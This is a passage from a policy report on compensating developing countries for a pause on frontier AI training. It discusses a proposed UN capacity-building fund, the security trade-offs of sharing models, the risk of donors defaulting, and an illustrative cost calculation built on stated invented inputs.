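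Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published by the United Nations. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a separate UN network that would share expertise. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a capacity-building fund in September.

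On 23 November, more than two years after the advisory body's report, the fund was still a proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the money. Two days after the Bridgetown summit, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union, two of the fund's most obvious potential donors, had objected to the resolution, though governments can dislike a resolution on governance and still pay for training.

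The fund would not compensate countries for restrictions. Its designers based its size on what the least prepared countries need, and its grants would depend on a country's progress in building AI capacity, not on whether it had accepted limits on frontier AI.

### Sharing the danger

The strongest objection to benefit-sharing is that it can hand dangerous abilities to more people, as Canada did when it gave India a reactor as foreign aid. How much this matters depends on what a country receives:

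| What a country receives | Can someone else stop misuse? | Can a foreign supplier take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines, connections and training | There is little to misuse | No, though it can stop future payments |
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | Often, by refusing requests or closing accounts | Yes |
| Computing power in a foreign data centre | Partly, by watching for large training runs | Yes |
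| A model to download and keep | No | No |

As a country moves from the second row to the last, it gains independence and everyone else loses the power to intervene. No design removes that conflict for the most dangerous models. The conflict is minor for weaker models, so a regime could release older ones for download once testers had found that they add little to what criminals already have.

Sharing could also speed up the race that a pause is meant to slow. If a leading country gives chips or techniques to a close rival, the rival may decide that it can win after all. This is a reason not to compensate China with American training methods, but it hardly applies to Malawi, which won't be in the race.

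Refusing to share defensive AI can also endanger the country that withholds it. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Criminals who take over computers in a badly defended country can use them to attack others. The United States shares data on orbiting objects even with China, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. The same self-interest should lead it to share, under supervision, AI that finds and repairs security flaws.

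### Breaking the promise

A government gives up its freedom to train large models on the day it signs, but the money comes later and may not come at all. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they reached that figure two years late. If promised AI doesn't come, a country that has built its health service around it may end up worse off than one that never received an offer.

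Negotiators can reduce this risk by collecting money up front. Donors could put the first few years' payments into an account they can't withdraw from and back the rest with binding pledges like Gavi's. They could also copy the ozone fund's fixed contributions and shared control.

Copying the ozone treaty's response to missing aid would be more dangerous. A developing country that keeps using CFCs for another year because donors haven't paid slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery, but letting a country train a model above the ceiling for the same reason could cause the catastrophe the ceiling is meant to prevent. The penalty should therefore fall on the donor. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the principles of his Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. Members of an AI treaty could go further and bar a defaulting country's AI companies from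 their markets until it paid. This might work on a medium-sized donor. Belize and Malawi seem unlikely to use it against the United States, although the European Union, India and Brazil together might.

### A two-year pause with every choice applied

In this illustration, which uses the same country of 50 million people, the United States, China and the other main developers agree to a two-year pause on the largest training runs. As before, AI is worth $100 a year to each person, a fifth of that value depends on the blocked models, and a quarter of the people could have used them. The new inputs are also invented, except for the size of the UN's proposed fund.

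| Design choice | What changes | Loss left at the end of two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $500 million |
| A narrow scope | Only 12% of AI's value needs blocked models | $300 million |
| Exemptions for medicine and other named uses | The share falls to 10% | $250 million |
| A fund that brings new people online | 1.25 million people gain $90 each | $137.5 million |

The table omits guaranteed access because the calculation already assumes that people can keep using approved models. Without the guarantee, the loss could be several times as large. The table also omits the time limit, but each further year of the pause would cost another $125 million.

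The fund's line assumes that donors give the UN's $3 billion and that it is divided equally among the roughly 1.2 billion people in the least developed countries, which would give this country $125 million. If a phone, a connection and some training cost $100 per person, the money would equip 1.25 million people. If they used AI only in the second year of the pause, they would gain $112.5 million from permitted models. If they kept using it afterwards, their gains would cover the remainder of the country's loss about 13 months after the pause ended.

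So a fairly small fund could repay the country as a whole, mainly because so many people there can't use the AI that already exists. But this works only if the money is new, rather than taken from donors' existing health aid or money they would have given even without a pause.

Most of the people who gain from the fund are also not the people who lost. The 12.5 million who would have used the new models lose an average of $20 each, and the fund gives them nothing because they already have phones. A country such as India or Brazil might lose far more in total and receive little, since the fund focuses on the least prepared.

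Deaths are the hardest loss to repay. Suppose that, even with the exemption for medicine, the pause delays a new treatment by six months, and that the treatment would have saved 2,000 people a year in this country. A thousand people would die because of the delay. No later payment could help them, but money could save others. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the most effective malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. Even at five times that price, the country's $125 million would save 5,000 people, five times as many as the delay killed. But the UN's fund would pay for computing, data and AI skills, not malaria programmes. If repaying lost lives is the aim, donors should give cash and let the country choose how to spend it.

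Money doesn't give countries a say in the rules, which was the main issue in Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. The ozone fund gave developing countries half the seats. Under the UN's plan for AI, representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee with donors and UN agencies and help decide how to spend the money, but they would have no vote on whether the pause continued.
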